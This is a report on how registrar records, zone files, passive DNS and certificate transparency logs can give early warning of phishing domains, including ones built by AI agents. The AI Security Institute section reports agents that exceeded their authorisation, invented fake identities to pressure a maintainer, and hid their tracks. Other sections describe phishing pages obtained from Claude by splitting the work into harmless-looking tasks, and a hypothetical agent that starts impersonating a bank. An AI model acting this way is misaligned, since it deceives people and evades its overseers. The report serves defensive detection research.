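# Domain registrations and certificate transparency logs as early signals of phishing sites built by AI agents

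## What records does a phishing site leave before anyone visits it?

A phisher builds a web page that imitates the login page of a bank, mail service or employer, sends people a link to it, and collects the passwords or card numbers they type in. The link needs a domain name (the example.com part of a web address), and phishers who want a convincing one often buy it. Several organisations must help set up a new domain name before it works in a browser, and each keeps a record. Some of these records are public, and some exist before the first victim receives the link.

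That last fact has drawn interest because of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. Agents can now buy domains and put sites online for their operators, the people or firms they act for. The same records might therefore show that an agent has begun to build a phishing site. Nearly everything known about the records comes from phishing run by people, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for the basic steps, since a domain needs the same entries in the same systems whether a person or a program orders it.

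### The order and the registry

Take an invented bank, Tarnwick Bank, whose customers log in at tarnwickbank.com. A phisher decides to buy tarnwickbank-login.com.

The phisher goes to a registrar, a company that sells domain names. The registrar doesn't own the names, so it asks the registry whether the one the customer wants is free and then claims it for them, as Affinito, Sommese and colleagues explain in *Domain Name Lifetimes*. A registry is the organisation that runs all the names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com. The customer pays for one to ten years and can cancel within five days for a refund.

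Ordering the domain leaves the most detailed record of any step, but the public can't see it. The registrar knows which account bought the name, the name and address the customer gave, the card used, and what else the account has bought. If the order came through a programming interface, the registrar also has a record of those calls. Registrars can use these records to stop a phishing site very early. Affinito and colleagues describe registrars that discover a domain was bought with a stolen credit card and take it down, mostly before it has done any harm. If an agent placed the order through its operator's account, these records would also include the operator's identity and payment method, which probably wouldn't appear in any public record.

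The registry then enters the name in its database and, once the customer has chosen name servers, publishes a pointer to them, called the delegation. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, is organized as a tree, so the .com registry records which name servers hold the address of the machine behind tarnwickbank-login.com, but not the address itself. The zone file is the registry's full list of delegated names, with the name servers for each.

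A zone file lists domain names and their name servers. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, requires the registries of generic endings such as .com and .xyz to share their zone files through a central service, where researchers and security companies can apply for access. Registries of country endings such as .de or .nl don't have to do this. Zone files contain no information about who bought a domain, and daily copies miss any domain that was added and removed between two copies.

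People used to look up a domain's buyer in WHOIS, a public service that for decades returned the owner's name and contact details along with the registration dates. On 28 January 2025, ICANN retired WHOIS for generic domain endings in favour of the Registration Data Access Protocol, or RDAP (ICANN, 2025). ICANN's history of the two systems (2025) dates the first RDAP documents to March 2015 and the contract changes that ended the duty to provide WHOIS to 2023. According to the registrar Dynadot, RDAP gives the general public basic data but can give authenticated parties, such as law enforcement, fuller records.

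This loss matters less for catching phishers because criminals seldom gave true details in the first place. In *New (and Newly-Changed) Fully Qualified Domain Names (FQDNs)*, a talk he gave as head of the DNS data company Farsight Security, Vixie (2015) listed their habits as giving missing or untrustworthy contacts, using privacy services that stand in for the owner, and paying with stolen cards. The details still useful to an outsider are mostly the creation date, which gives the domain's age, and the name of the registrar, the company that could look up the account.

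### Addresses, mail and passive DNS

The phisher, or the hosting company on the phisher's behalf, then adds DNS records for the name servers to return. An NS record names a domain's name servers. An A record gives the numeric address of the machine that serves the site. A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another, and many hosting platforms use it to attach a customer's domain to their own machines. An MX record names the machine that receives mail for the domain. A TXT record holds free text, which can include a list of the machines allowed to send mail in the domain's name. A phisher who wants to send the lure from tarnwickbank-login.com, or to read the replies, will also set up mail records, but one who sends it from somewhere else can leave them out.

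All of these records are public, but they can be hard to find without knowing the domain name. Anyone can look up tarnwickbank-login.com in the DNS, but an ordinary lookup covers one name at a time, and nobody at Tarnwick Bank knows which name to look up.

Passive DNS provides a history of which domain names existed, when they first appeared and where they pointed. A company builds this history by placing sensors next to resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, and storing the answers that come back. Farsight had more than 500 sensors in 2015. Vixie explains that it put them on the far side of large resolvers, where queries from thousands of users are already mixed, so that it could collect names without learning who had asked for them. The public can't freely browse the data. Farsight sold access to companies and agencies it had screened, and gave some unfunded academics free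 or subsidised access.

A domain can appear in a passive DNS feed only after someone looks it up. The first lookup might come from the phisher testing the page or from the first victim.

A newly registered domain is one that was registered recently, usually no more than 30 days ago. A newly observed domain is one that has just appeared for the first time in live DNS traffic or another feed, whatever its age. If a phisher buys a domain and leaves it idle for a year, it is newly observed on the day of the attack but no longer newly registered. On one day in May 2015, Farsight counted 176,366 new domains, a pace of about 64 million a year and more than three times the net growth that Verisign reported for the industry. Vixie attributed the gap mainly to counting rules. Farsight counted names that people create under shared endings, which Verisign left out, and it didn't subtract expired names.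 He also acknowledged that a few of the "new" domains were old ones that a recently added sensor had just detected.

On the same day, 7.8 million new hostnames (full names such as login.example.com) appeared. Vixie believed many of them were random or encoded strings that software had generated, so anyone watching for new names has to filter heavily.

### The certificate and the public log

Browsers warn people off unencrypted pages, and encryption requires a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, a certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the domain, typically by asking for a particular file on the site or a particular DNS record. The CA doesn't ask what the site is for, so the buyer of tarnwickbank-login.com passes by showing control of that domain.

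Software usually handles the whole exchange with the certificate authority (CA). Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), which sets the terms on which Chrome trusts a CA, discourages human involvement in routine certificate requests and requires CAs to support automated ones by 15 March 2027. An automated request therefore doesn't indicate that an AI agent is at work, because ordinary businesses get their certificates the same way.

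The CA then has to enter the certificate in a certificate transparency (CT) log, a public, append-only record. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, designed these logs to counter a different crime, in which someone impersonates a site at its real address. If a CA, through a mistake or a break-in, gave a stranger a certificate for tarnwickbank.com itself, the stranger could pose as the bank there, and the bank would have no way of knowing that the certificate existed. If every certificate has to go into a public log, the bank can look for ones it never ordered. The design relies on domain owners to watch the logs, which don't prevent or detect anything on their own.

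The certificate for tarnwickbank-login.com was properly issued, since the CA gave it to the domain's rightful holder. Catching phishing is a side use of CT, and it works only because a phisher's certificate has to be logged like everyone else's. In *Finding Phish in a Haystack*, Drichel, Drury and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a small open-source tool named Phishing Catcher and to a 2018 search of the logs by Scheitle and colleagues, which found more than 125,000 certificates likely to impersonate a few popular services.

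Logging usually goes like this:

1. The CA drafts the certificate and adds a "poison" marker that makes browsers refuse it. It signs this precertificate and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is its promise that the entry is in the log or soon will be.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and hands it to the applicant.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps.

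Browsers require websites to use logged certificates. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and a longer one needs three. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements, and Mozilla sets the same minimums for Firefox.

The most useful feature of this procedure for early warning is that the precertificate goes to the logs before the certificate exists, and so before the phisher can show anyone a page with a valid certificate. Since 15 June 2026, the Chrome root policy has required CAs to submit the precertificate to at least one log before issuing the certificate. DigiCert, a large CA, had let customers keep certificates out of the logs if they wanted a name to stay private, but announced that it would end this option on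 1 June. Losing the option makes little difference to phishers, because browsers already warned visitors about unlogged certificates.

A log would be worth much less if its operator could quietly take an entry out again. The protection is a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes, where a hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the input changes. Take a log with four certificates whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The log hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

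root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

The log's operator signs this root and publishes it. To prove that the first certificate is in the log, the operator supplies b and H(c, d), and anyone can recompute the root and compare. The proof stays short as the log grows, with about 30 hashes for a billion entries. A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. If three more certificates arrive, the operator supplies one hash that covers all three. An auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new one. An operator who had dropped or altered any of the first four certificates couldn't supply a hash that gives this result. If an operator shows different roots to different people, the signatures on both roots prove the fraud.

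A phisher can delete tarnwickbank-login.com an hour after buying it, and the entry for its certificate will stay in the certificate transparency log. Zone files and live DNS don't keep a lasting record like this.

Programs called monitors read the logs. A monitor fetches each new entry, checks that the entries produce the root the log has signed, and searches them for names of interest. Laurie and colleagues forbid log operators to set any conditions on who may read, so Tarnwick Bank, a security company or a student can run a monitor. The volume of certificates makes this difficult. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a free CA, issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs repeatedly became overloaded when readers tried to download everything, and the limits that followed forced monitors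 to read very slowly.

The older logs returned the timestamp at once but had a grace period, by convention 24 hours, to add the entry, so a certificate could be in use for most of a day before any monitor could see it. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, proposed closing this gap with a log that gathers requests for about a second, adds them to the tree and only then returns the timestamps. Let's Encrypt has since moved to this design, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes the older type in the past tense.

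Monitors had to change too, because the new logs are read differently. Chrome at first required at least one timestamp from an older type of log. DeBlasio (2025) recalls in *Discussion* that this was partly because monitors without the new software would otherwise miss some certificates. In November 2025 he proposed dropping the rule, after the operators of many major monitors told him they could read both types. A bank that relies on a monitor it built some years ago might want to check that it can read the new logs.

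A log entry contains the domain names, the issuing CA and some dates, but nothing about the buyer or the payment. Drichel and colleagues point out that the fields other than the names barely differ between certificates from the same CA, which makes the names the most promising thing to examine. Even the names can be incomplete, because the entry contains no page addresses and a wildcard certificate covers every hostname under a domain without listing them.

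### The page and the lure

Next, the phisher uploads the copied login page. The hosting company can see it, and so can anyone who knows the address, but some phishing sites show a harmless page to visitors from outside the country they target, which can fool a scanner. The phisher then sends the lure, an email or text message with the link. The recipients and the companies that carry the message see it, but the general public doesn't.

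Most existing protection starts only at this point, when someone reports the link, a blocklist adds it, and browsers begin to warn visitors. Drichel and colleagues describe the time before the listing as a window in which victims have no protection. The earlier records could provide lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the first harm to a victim. The amount of lead time depends on how fast the records appear and how long the phisher waits before attacking, and an agent might not wait at all.

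### Kinds of lookalike

These records help Tarnwick Bank only if somebody notices that a domain name imitates the bank's. A lookalike domain is designed to be mistaken for another organisation's, and there are a few standard ways to create one. The first four examples below come from IT-Online, a South African news site, and the fifth from Vixie's talk.

- A misspelling: googkle.com.
- Similar characters: a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a, which most people can't tell apart on a screen.
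- The brand plus an extra word: netflix-login.com. The invented tarnwickbank-login.com belongs here.
- Another ending: the brand's usual name, but under .net or .io.
- The brand in a subdomain: paypal-services.com.webapps-service.co, where the registered domain is only webapps-service.co.

Registries record only the registered domain, so a brand name placed in a subdomain doesn't appear in the zone file. The file would list only webapps-service.co, for example, which looks innocent. The brand name does appear in the DNS records, in passive DNS once somebody looks up the full hostname, and in the CT log unless the phisher uses a wildcard certificate.

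Lookalikes of well-known names are common. A study by the company Decodo, reported by IT-Online, found 28,212 registered variations on the addresses of 20 popular sites in January 2026. Live.com alone had 2,924, or 13% of the variations that Decodo considered plausible. The article calls them all deceptive, which is surely too strong. The study counted registered names, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone checked what each was for. Ordinary words such as "love" and "five" are only one letter away from "live", and the article itself mentions Mike Rowe, a Canadian teenager who registered mikerowesoft.com for his small web design business.

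### Bought or broken into

Unlike tarnwickbank-login.com, many phishing sites don't start with the purchase of a domain. The phisher may instead break into an existing website, such as a small bakery's, and put the fake login page in a folder there. The bakery's domain is then called a compromised domain, to distinguish it from a maliciously registered domain, which somebody bought for abuse.

A compromised domain, such as a bakery's, leaves almost none of the traces described above. The attacker doesn't order a domain, so the registry has no new entry, and the creation date may be ten years old. The site also already has a certificate, which the bakery requested in good faith. Drichel and colleagues count this among the harder problems for detection from the logs. An exception is when an intruder adds a new hostname, such as tarnwickbank.bakery.example, and gets a certificate for it. That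 certificate would appear in a CT log with the brand name visible.

Many hosting services give each customer a hostname under the service's own domain, so a phisher can open an account instead of buying a domain. In one of Vixie's examples, a hostname beginning with "paypal-secure" sat under the harmless-looking tempcloudsite.com. An AI agent could also set up a site this way. The platform's account records would then be its earliest trace, and if the platform covers all its customers with one wildcard certificate, the CT logs would contain no sign of the site.

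## Can AI agents build phishing infrastructure, and have they?

An AI agent can already buy a domain, set up its DNS records and put a site on it through an ordinary commercial service, with very little human help. At least one espionage group has had AI do this for phishing, according to the company whose model the group used. It's much less clear how often this happens, or whether an agent would pose as a real company without being asked.

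### How an agent buys a domain

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which sells domains and hosts websites, announced a protocol that lets agents shop for these services themselves. It had designed the protocol with the payments company Stripe. Cloudflare (2026) divides it into three parts:

- Discovery: the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services, such as domain registration and hosting, and picks the ones its task needs.
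- Authorization: Stripe vouches for the operator's identity. Cloudflare then opens an account for the operator, or asks for access to an existing one, and returns a token that lets the agent use it.
- Payment: Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token to bill. The agent never sees a card number.

A piano teacher who wants an AI agent to set up a booking site has to log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and add a payment method if her Stripe account has none. If she is already a Cloudflare customer, she also has to grant access to her account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists one more human task, deciding which code changes to merge. The agent does everything else, including setting up the DNS records and the certificate, and she doesn't have to approve the domain name.

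In Cloudflare's own demonstration video, an agent seems to have bought the wrong domain. InfoQ quotes a viewer who noticed that the prompt asked for superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. The mistake was harmless, but using the same name under a different top-level domain is a standard way to create a lookalike. If another company had owned superseal.club, anyone monitoring for imitations of it would have seen one appear, even though no fraud was involved.

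InfoQ reported that no other major cloud provider offered anything comparable, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required a person to create the account. That requirement is a small obstacle for a phisher, who can open an account by hand once and leave the rest to an agent.

### What the $100 limit restrains

By default, Stripe lets an agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Cloudflare offers this limit as reassurance to customers who worry that an agent will run up a bill by buying dozens of domains. It should work well for that purpose, since an agent buying domains at $10 each could get only ten a month from one provider. The limit would also contain the spending of an agent stuck in a loop, paying repeatedly for the same thing.

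The spending limit does little to prevent phishing. A phisher may need only one convincing name, and tarnwickbank-login.com would cost no more than the piano teacher's domain. The limit is the same whatever the name, and it doesn't affect free services. The operator can raise it. It also applies to each provider separately, and InfoQ counts several dozen other providers in the scheme, though the ones it names sell services such as databases and messaging rather than domains.

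The limit protects an operator from a careless agent. It does little to stop a criminal who wants the agent to buy lookalike domains, though it might slow the purchase of hundreds at a time. An agent also saves the most effort on bulk purchases, since a person can register a single domain by hand in a few minutes.

The identity check probably matters more. A phisher using the protocol would first have to get past Stripe's login, and would leave account records with both Stripe and Cloudflare. But Cloudflare lets any platform with signed-in users take Stripe's place, and then relies on that platform to identify the customer.

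### Tests of what models can do

Language models could copy login pages by 2023. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a test that year in which Begou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make basic phishing pages, which took 29 seconds on average. Only 31.25% of attempts succeeded, partly because the model could take in just 16,384 tokens (word fragments) at a time. GPT-5, released in 2025, can take in 400,000, so that obstacle is mostly gone.

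A phishing site also needs a domain and DNS records, not just a page. *Automating Phishing Infrastructure Development Using AI Agents* (2025) is the abstract of a talk by security researchers Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, scheduled for 4 August 2025 at the BSides Las Vegas security conference. They planned to have GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek register phishing domains, configure DNS records, deploy imitation sites and harvest credentials, with and without human help. They would measure how often the models finished, how much it cost, how long it took, how much a person had to step in, and whether the models got past registrars' defences.

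No other project described here tests the question so directly, but the two don't appear to have published their results. Only the abstract is available, and it contains no figures. One paragraph describes the tests as still to come, while another mentions findings that phishing infrastructure is becoming "increasingly scalable and accessible". The abstract shows that two people who know the field thought the models of mid-2025 could do the work, but not how reliably the models did it. Newer models have since replaced all three.

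*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on phishing emails, in which 101 participants were divided into four groups and sent a message containing a link. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for messages from human experts, 54% for fully automated messages, and 56% for automated messages with some human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the last three rates are indistinguishable, but all are far above the control group's.

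If a model can research the targets and write the messages as well as an expert, a phisher has less work left once the domain is ready, so there might be less time between registration and attack for an early warning. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't involve domains or measure that time.

### When a criminal directs the agent

Outside the laboratory, it matters whether a person asked for the fake site or the agent made it on its own initiative. A criminal may order one from an agent, and nearly all the evidence concerns this case. An agent given a lawful money-making task by an honest operator may gradually start posing as a known company because that earns more. An agent may also adopt a false identity in the middle of an unrelated task.

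The clearest case comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls one group GTG-20006 and says its methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. The group built AI workflows that researched and registered domains, then configured hosting for phishing emails. Other workflows sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The group's human operators intervened mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

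If Anthropic's account is right, AI has registered domains for phishing with little human involvement. Outsiders can't check the account against the original conversations. The group had a platform for imitating government bodies, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the registered domains were lookalikes. This matters for detection because phishers can also send email from a domain with an invented, respectable-sounding name, which a search for names resembling a ministry's wouldn't find.

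Another group, GTG-50020, did use lookalike domains. This Russian-speaking, financially motivated group sent victims to imitations of identity-verification sites. These sites relayed everything to the real service, so victims completed a real identity check while the group captured their sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an agent registered the domains. The group also used bots to open accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces, and those accounts passed the platforms' identity checks. If criminals can get verified accounts on these platforms, they may be able to get them from payment companies too, which would weaken the protection that Stripe's vouching provides.

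In an Iranian case, GTG-30006, Claude's contribution was the web pages, including a fake login page for ESET antivirus software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it did worse when the user broke the project into small web-development jobs that each looked harmless. A request for a login form contains little evidence of phishing, and the address where the form will be hosted might provide it. The registrar has the opposite problem because it sees the domain name before any page exists.

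Some deceptive domains in Anthropic's cases were unrelated to phishing. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, registered a name that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the name served as branding for a shop that sold stolen card details, in which case a phishing monitor that flagged it would have found a different crime. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, whose domains it registered within ten weeks in mid-2025, and used Claude to write and rewrite the articles.

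Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common AI-built phishing is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study from the same company, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, which lets the model run commands and edit files itself, so most of these accounts were already using agents. The most common purpose was writing malware (560 accounts).

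Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of that year, while some kinds of activity inside victims' networks increased. The phishing category covers every kind of phishing, including emails with infected attachments and no site, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that agents built fewer phishing sites. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts for which they had enough detail, and their study period ended a month before Cloudflare and Stripe announced their protocol.

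### Automated phishing without a lookalike domain

Another difficulty, based on evidence from outside Anthropic, is that a heavily automated campaign may not need a lookalike domain. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* (2026), by the security company Huntress, describes a subscription service that helps criminals get into Microsoft 365 accounts. Huntress found the service through incidents at organisations it protects.

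The service relies on device code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on a television or similar device by entering a short code on another screen. An attacker can start such a sign-in and persuade the victim to enter the code. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page and passes the usual security checks, so the attacker gains access without a fake login page. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used a form of this technique as its main way into accounts.

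Huntress reports that these attacks rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The starting level was probably low. Microsoft (2026) describes the technique's use in the first quarter as an early sign, not yet on the scale of the main email threats. For comparison, it counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks that quarter, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier.

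IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) describes AI doing tasks that don't involve buying a domain. The AI wrote a different email for each target in a wave that hit 344 organisations. After a break-in, it read the victim's inbox, calendar and documents to find payments worth hijacking, and planned whom to impersonate next.

The campaign did need infrastructure, but it relied on the reputations of existing services. It hosted its landing pages on Cloudflare Workers and routed its links through redirects belonging to well-known security companies. Huntress linked 57.5% of the attacks to two other providers, the hosting platform Railway and BL Networks, which runs a server rental service that takes payment in cryptocurrency. Huntress prevented more than 600 incidents by blocking Railway's addresses for its customers, but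 the attackers moved to BL Networks within days.

An employer watching zone files and CT logs for imitations of its name could easily have missed all of this. The hosting companies' account records would have been a better place to look.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) draws on OpenAI's misuse reports to argue that criminals often add AI to methods they already use. It describes the immediate danger as more numerous and more believable attacks, not necessarily attacks that AI carries out from start to finish. The Huntress findings fit that description well. GTG-20006 fits it less well because the AI also acquired the infrastructure, though people still chose the targets.

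### When an honest operator's agent drifts

None of the incidents above began with a lawful task, and none is a documented case of an agent drifting into impersonation, so what follows is hypothetical.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to earn commission by referring new customers to banks. The agent registers tarnwickbank-offers.com because a name containing the brand attracts more clicks, and it writes the page as if the bank had published it. Visitors enter their account details to claim an offer. The operator didn't ask for any of this and might not find out until the bank complains.

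Each element of the story is plausible. The superseal.cc purchase suggests that an agent can buy a domain its operator didn't request, and the incident described next suggests that an agent can deceive people when deception helps with its task. But neither incident involved earning money or posing as a company, so they are weak evidence of how likely these elements are to occur together.

Registrars would find a case like this unfamiliar, because the order would come from a real customer with a valid card and perhaps years of ordinary purchases. A registrar that checked for stolen cards or false contact details would find nothing wrong, so the domain name might be the only early sign of phishing.

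### When an agent invents identities unprompted

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had set seven models to solve security challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

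In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs, though most of those 17 came from one agent's sustained effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After it was challenged publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

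Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that the deception arose from its pursuit of the task. A faulty prompt was partly responsible, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The test was a hacking challenge run with the filters off, so it is a poor guide to what an agent would do while building someone's website.

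AISI doesn't report any domain registration. The false identities seem to have been accounts created for invented people on GitHub, which hosted the project. Such accounts wouldn't appear in zone files or CT logs. For an agent that needs a false identity quickly, an account on an existing platform is also easier to get than a domain, which costs money and takes some setup.

The activity had been going on for about three days when AISI's security monitoring first detected data leaving its network through Tor, a service that disguises the origin of internet traffic. One agent had also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so attributing those accounts to a single agent would have been wrong.

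## How early and how completely do public records show a new domain?

If a phisher gets a certificate soon after buying a domain, an outsider can often learn of the domain within an hour. But in the best measurement available, fewer than half of new domains had a certificate before the daily zone file listed them, and a small group never appeared in the zone file.

That measurement comes from *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024), a study of new domains under generic endings such as .com and .shop. *MANTIS* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious domains through shared hosting, reports that passive DNS covers around 90% of the domains on the internet. The table lists these figures with the access rules.

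| Record | Delay after registration | Coverage | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily zone file | Up to a day, or several days if the registry publishes late | Nearly all working domains under generic endings, but few country endings | Applicants whom the registry approves |
| CT logs | 45 minutes or less for half of the domains found this way | 42% of new generic domains before the zone file listed them | Anyone |
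| Passive DNS | Until somebody looks the name up near a sensor | Around 90% of domains | Mostly paying customers |

The 90% figure doesn't describe speed, since the first lookup may come from the first victim.

### How DarkDNS found new domains

Sommese and colleagues wanted to know how many new domains the daily zone files show late or never. From 1 November 2023 to 31 January 2024, they ran a process with five steps:

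1. They read a live stream of precertificates from the CT logs, extracted the domain names, and discarded any that the latest zone files already contained.
2. They asked RDAP, the registration lookup service, when each remaining domain was registered and through which registrar.
3. They looked up each domain's addresses and name servers every ten minutes for 48 hours. They sent the name server queries straight to the registry's machines, so that a badly configured domain wouldn't look like a deleted one.
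4. They compared the registration time with the time of the certificate, to check that the domain really was new.
5. They picked out the domains that never appeared in any zone file during the study, allowing three extra days for files that came out late.

The process found 6.8 million domains before they appeared in the zone files, equal to 42% of the 16.3 million new domains added to those files over the same three months. The share was 44% for .com and 34% for .site, but 83% for .bond.

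Half of the domains found through the certificate stream appeared there within 45 minutes of registration, and about 30% within 15 minutes. The stream revealed 42% of all new domains, so about one new domain in five had appeared within 45 minutes. Some of the delay came from the registries, because a new domain has to be in a registry's live records before a certificate authority can check it. The .com registry updates those records about once a minute, while most other generic registries take 15 to 30 minutes.

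The other 58% had no certificate yet when the zone file listed them, probably in some cases because the owner had left the name idle. A phisher who leaves a name idle will still want a certificate before sending out the link. A certificate issued days after registration may therefore still provide a warning before the attack, so the 42% probably understates how useful the logs are against phishing.

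A domain would probably be among the fast cases if an AI agent ordered it, its DNS records and its certificate in a single run. This is an inference from how such services work, since the study didn't distinguish domains bought by software from those bought by people.

### Domains that disappear within a day

About 1% of the domains in the certificate stream (68,042) never appeared in a zone file. Sommese and colleagues call these transient domains, meaning domains registered and removed between one daily copy of the zone file and the next.

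Some of the 68,042 domains turned out not to be new. RDAP returned nothing for about 34% of them, compared with 3% of newly registered domains in general. In some cases the registrar had already deleted the domain, or RDAP hadn't caught up with the registration. But about 97% of the domains without an RDAP answer had existed at some earlier time. Three CAs confirmed the likely explanation. The rules let a CA reuse an old check of who controls a domain, at the time for up to 398 days, so it could issue a certificate for a domain that had since expired.

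Sommese and colleagues removed every domain without an RDAP answer and some whose registration date was too old, leaving 42,358 confirmed transient domains, or 0.6% of all the domains the stream had found. The filter must also have removed some genuine transient domains. More than half of the confirmed domains were gone within six hours of registration.

It's hard to say how many of the transient domains were malicious. The researchers checked ten blocklists daily until the end of April 2024, and at least one list flagged 2,123 of the domains, or 5%. Nearly all of those listings came after the domain was gone. But two of the registrars that had sold the most transient domains said privately that, with few exceptions, they had removed them because of abuse, account suspensions or credit card fraud, and that honest cancellations were very rare.

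Neither source gives a reliable share of transient domains intended for phishing. The 5% figure is surely too low, because a domain that lasts six hours may be gone before it can be added to a blocklist. The registrars gave no numbers, and a buyer who pays with a stolen card is a criminal but may not intend to use the domain for phishing. Most transient domains probably did have dishonest buyers.

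A transient domain is in one sense a success, because a registrar usually removed it quickly. Sommese and colleagues worry more that others don't learn from the removal. A phisher banned by one registrar can move to another, which then has to find the same warning signs itself.

### How many the method missed

The Dutch registry, which runs .nl, let the researchers check their method against its complete records. Over the same three months, 714 .nl domains lasted less than 24 hours, and 334 of them never appeared in a zone file. The researchers had found only 99 of those 334, about 30%, through the certificate stream. If the stream missed the same share under generic top-level domains, the true number of transient domains there would be around 143,000. This is a rough estimate, because buyers of .nl domains may behave differently.

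Passive DNS data includes some new domains that certificate transparency (CT) logs miss. The researchers compared their CT-based stream with a commercial passive DNS feed from DomainTools for one day, 9 May 2024. The commercial feed contained about 5% more new domains, but the two overlapped by only about 60%. Together they contained 855 transient domains, only a third of which appeared in both. A bank with the commercial feed would therefore still gain a lot from also reading the CT logs.

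### Traffic to deleted domains

Some users may still reach a site after the registry has deleted its domain, because resolvers keep recent answers, typically for up to a day.

*Lost in Transit*, Sommese's 2025 follow-up talk at an ICANN meeting in Prague, described a public blocklist of transient domains. His system adds each domain about 30 minutes after its deletion and removes it after 24 hours. Quad9, a DNS resolver that blocks harmful domains, adopted the list and shared anonymised statistics.

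Quad9 blocked about 42,000 of these domains in April and May 2025, and 33,000 of them (78%) received at least one query after their deletion. About 60% received fewer than ten queries in the day, and 4% received more than 100. Some of the busiest looked like phishing:

- mbhbank.one, which probably imitated the bank at mbhbank.com, drew 32,110 queries in 24 hours.
- arborconsult.space drew 84,237. Many were for the DNS records that help mail servers verify a sender, and Sommese thinks the domain belonged to a spam campaign posing as a tree consultancy.
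- Two other domains each had more than 200 subdomains named after banks and payment companies, such as Santander and Revolut.

Not every query comes from a victim, since mail servers and security scanners look up names too. The statistics also begin only once a domain is on the blocklist, so they don't show how many people visited while the site was up. Sommese suggests that a resolver could log queries for every newly detected domain without blocking them, so that those for domains that turn out to be transient can be examined later. Despite these limits, the recorded traffic suggests that messages were still circulating after many of the domains had gone.

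### The case for faster zone data

A registry knows about a new domain as soon as it adds the name, so registries could close the gap most simply by sharing each change immediately. Verisign used to do something close to this for .com and .net, and Sommese and colleagues want registries to offer it again.

In September 2004 Verisign began updating its live records every three minutes, but it still published the zone file only twice a day. According to the proposal it later sent to ICANN, phishers changed a domain's name servers just after one copy of the file came out, carried out the fraud, and changed the servers back before the next copy. Verisign proposed to sell a feed of changes, updated every five minutes. Jones (2007), in *Proposal #2007003, DNS Update Service*, replied for ICANN that the service didn't appear to raise significant security, stability or competition issues.

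Subscribers signed a licence and paid a monthly fee. VeriSign's *Internationalized Domain Names ("IDN") DNS Updates* (2009) proposed a smaller version of the feed, limited to names in non-Latin scripts, with two kinds of licence. Registrars that needed the data only for their basic services would get a restrictive licence, and companies building products such as phishing alerts would get a broader one. Nobody had objected, and VeriSign expected the most likely objectors to be spammers and phishers.

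Sommese and colleagues report that attackers exploited the short interval between a domain's appearance in the original feed and its owner setting up protection. The people consulted about the feed had tried to think of a harmful use for it and found none. Verisign eventually ended the service over concerns about abuse by spammers.

Publishing a feed of new domains also raises a privacy objection, because people sometimes register their own names as domains. Sommese and colleagues, who built a public feed from CT logs, answered that the logs had already published every name in it. That answer wouldn't apply to a registry's feed, which would include domains without certificates. For generic endings, though, approved users can already see those names in the next zone file, so a faster feed would mainly let them see the names sooner.

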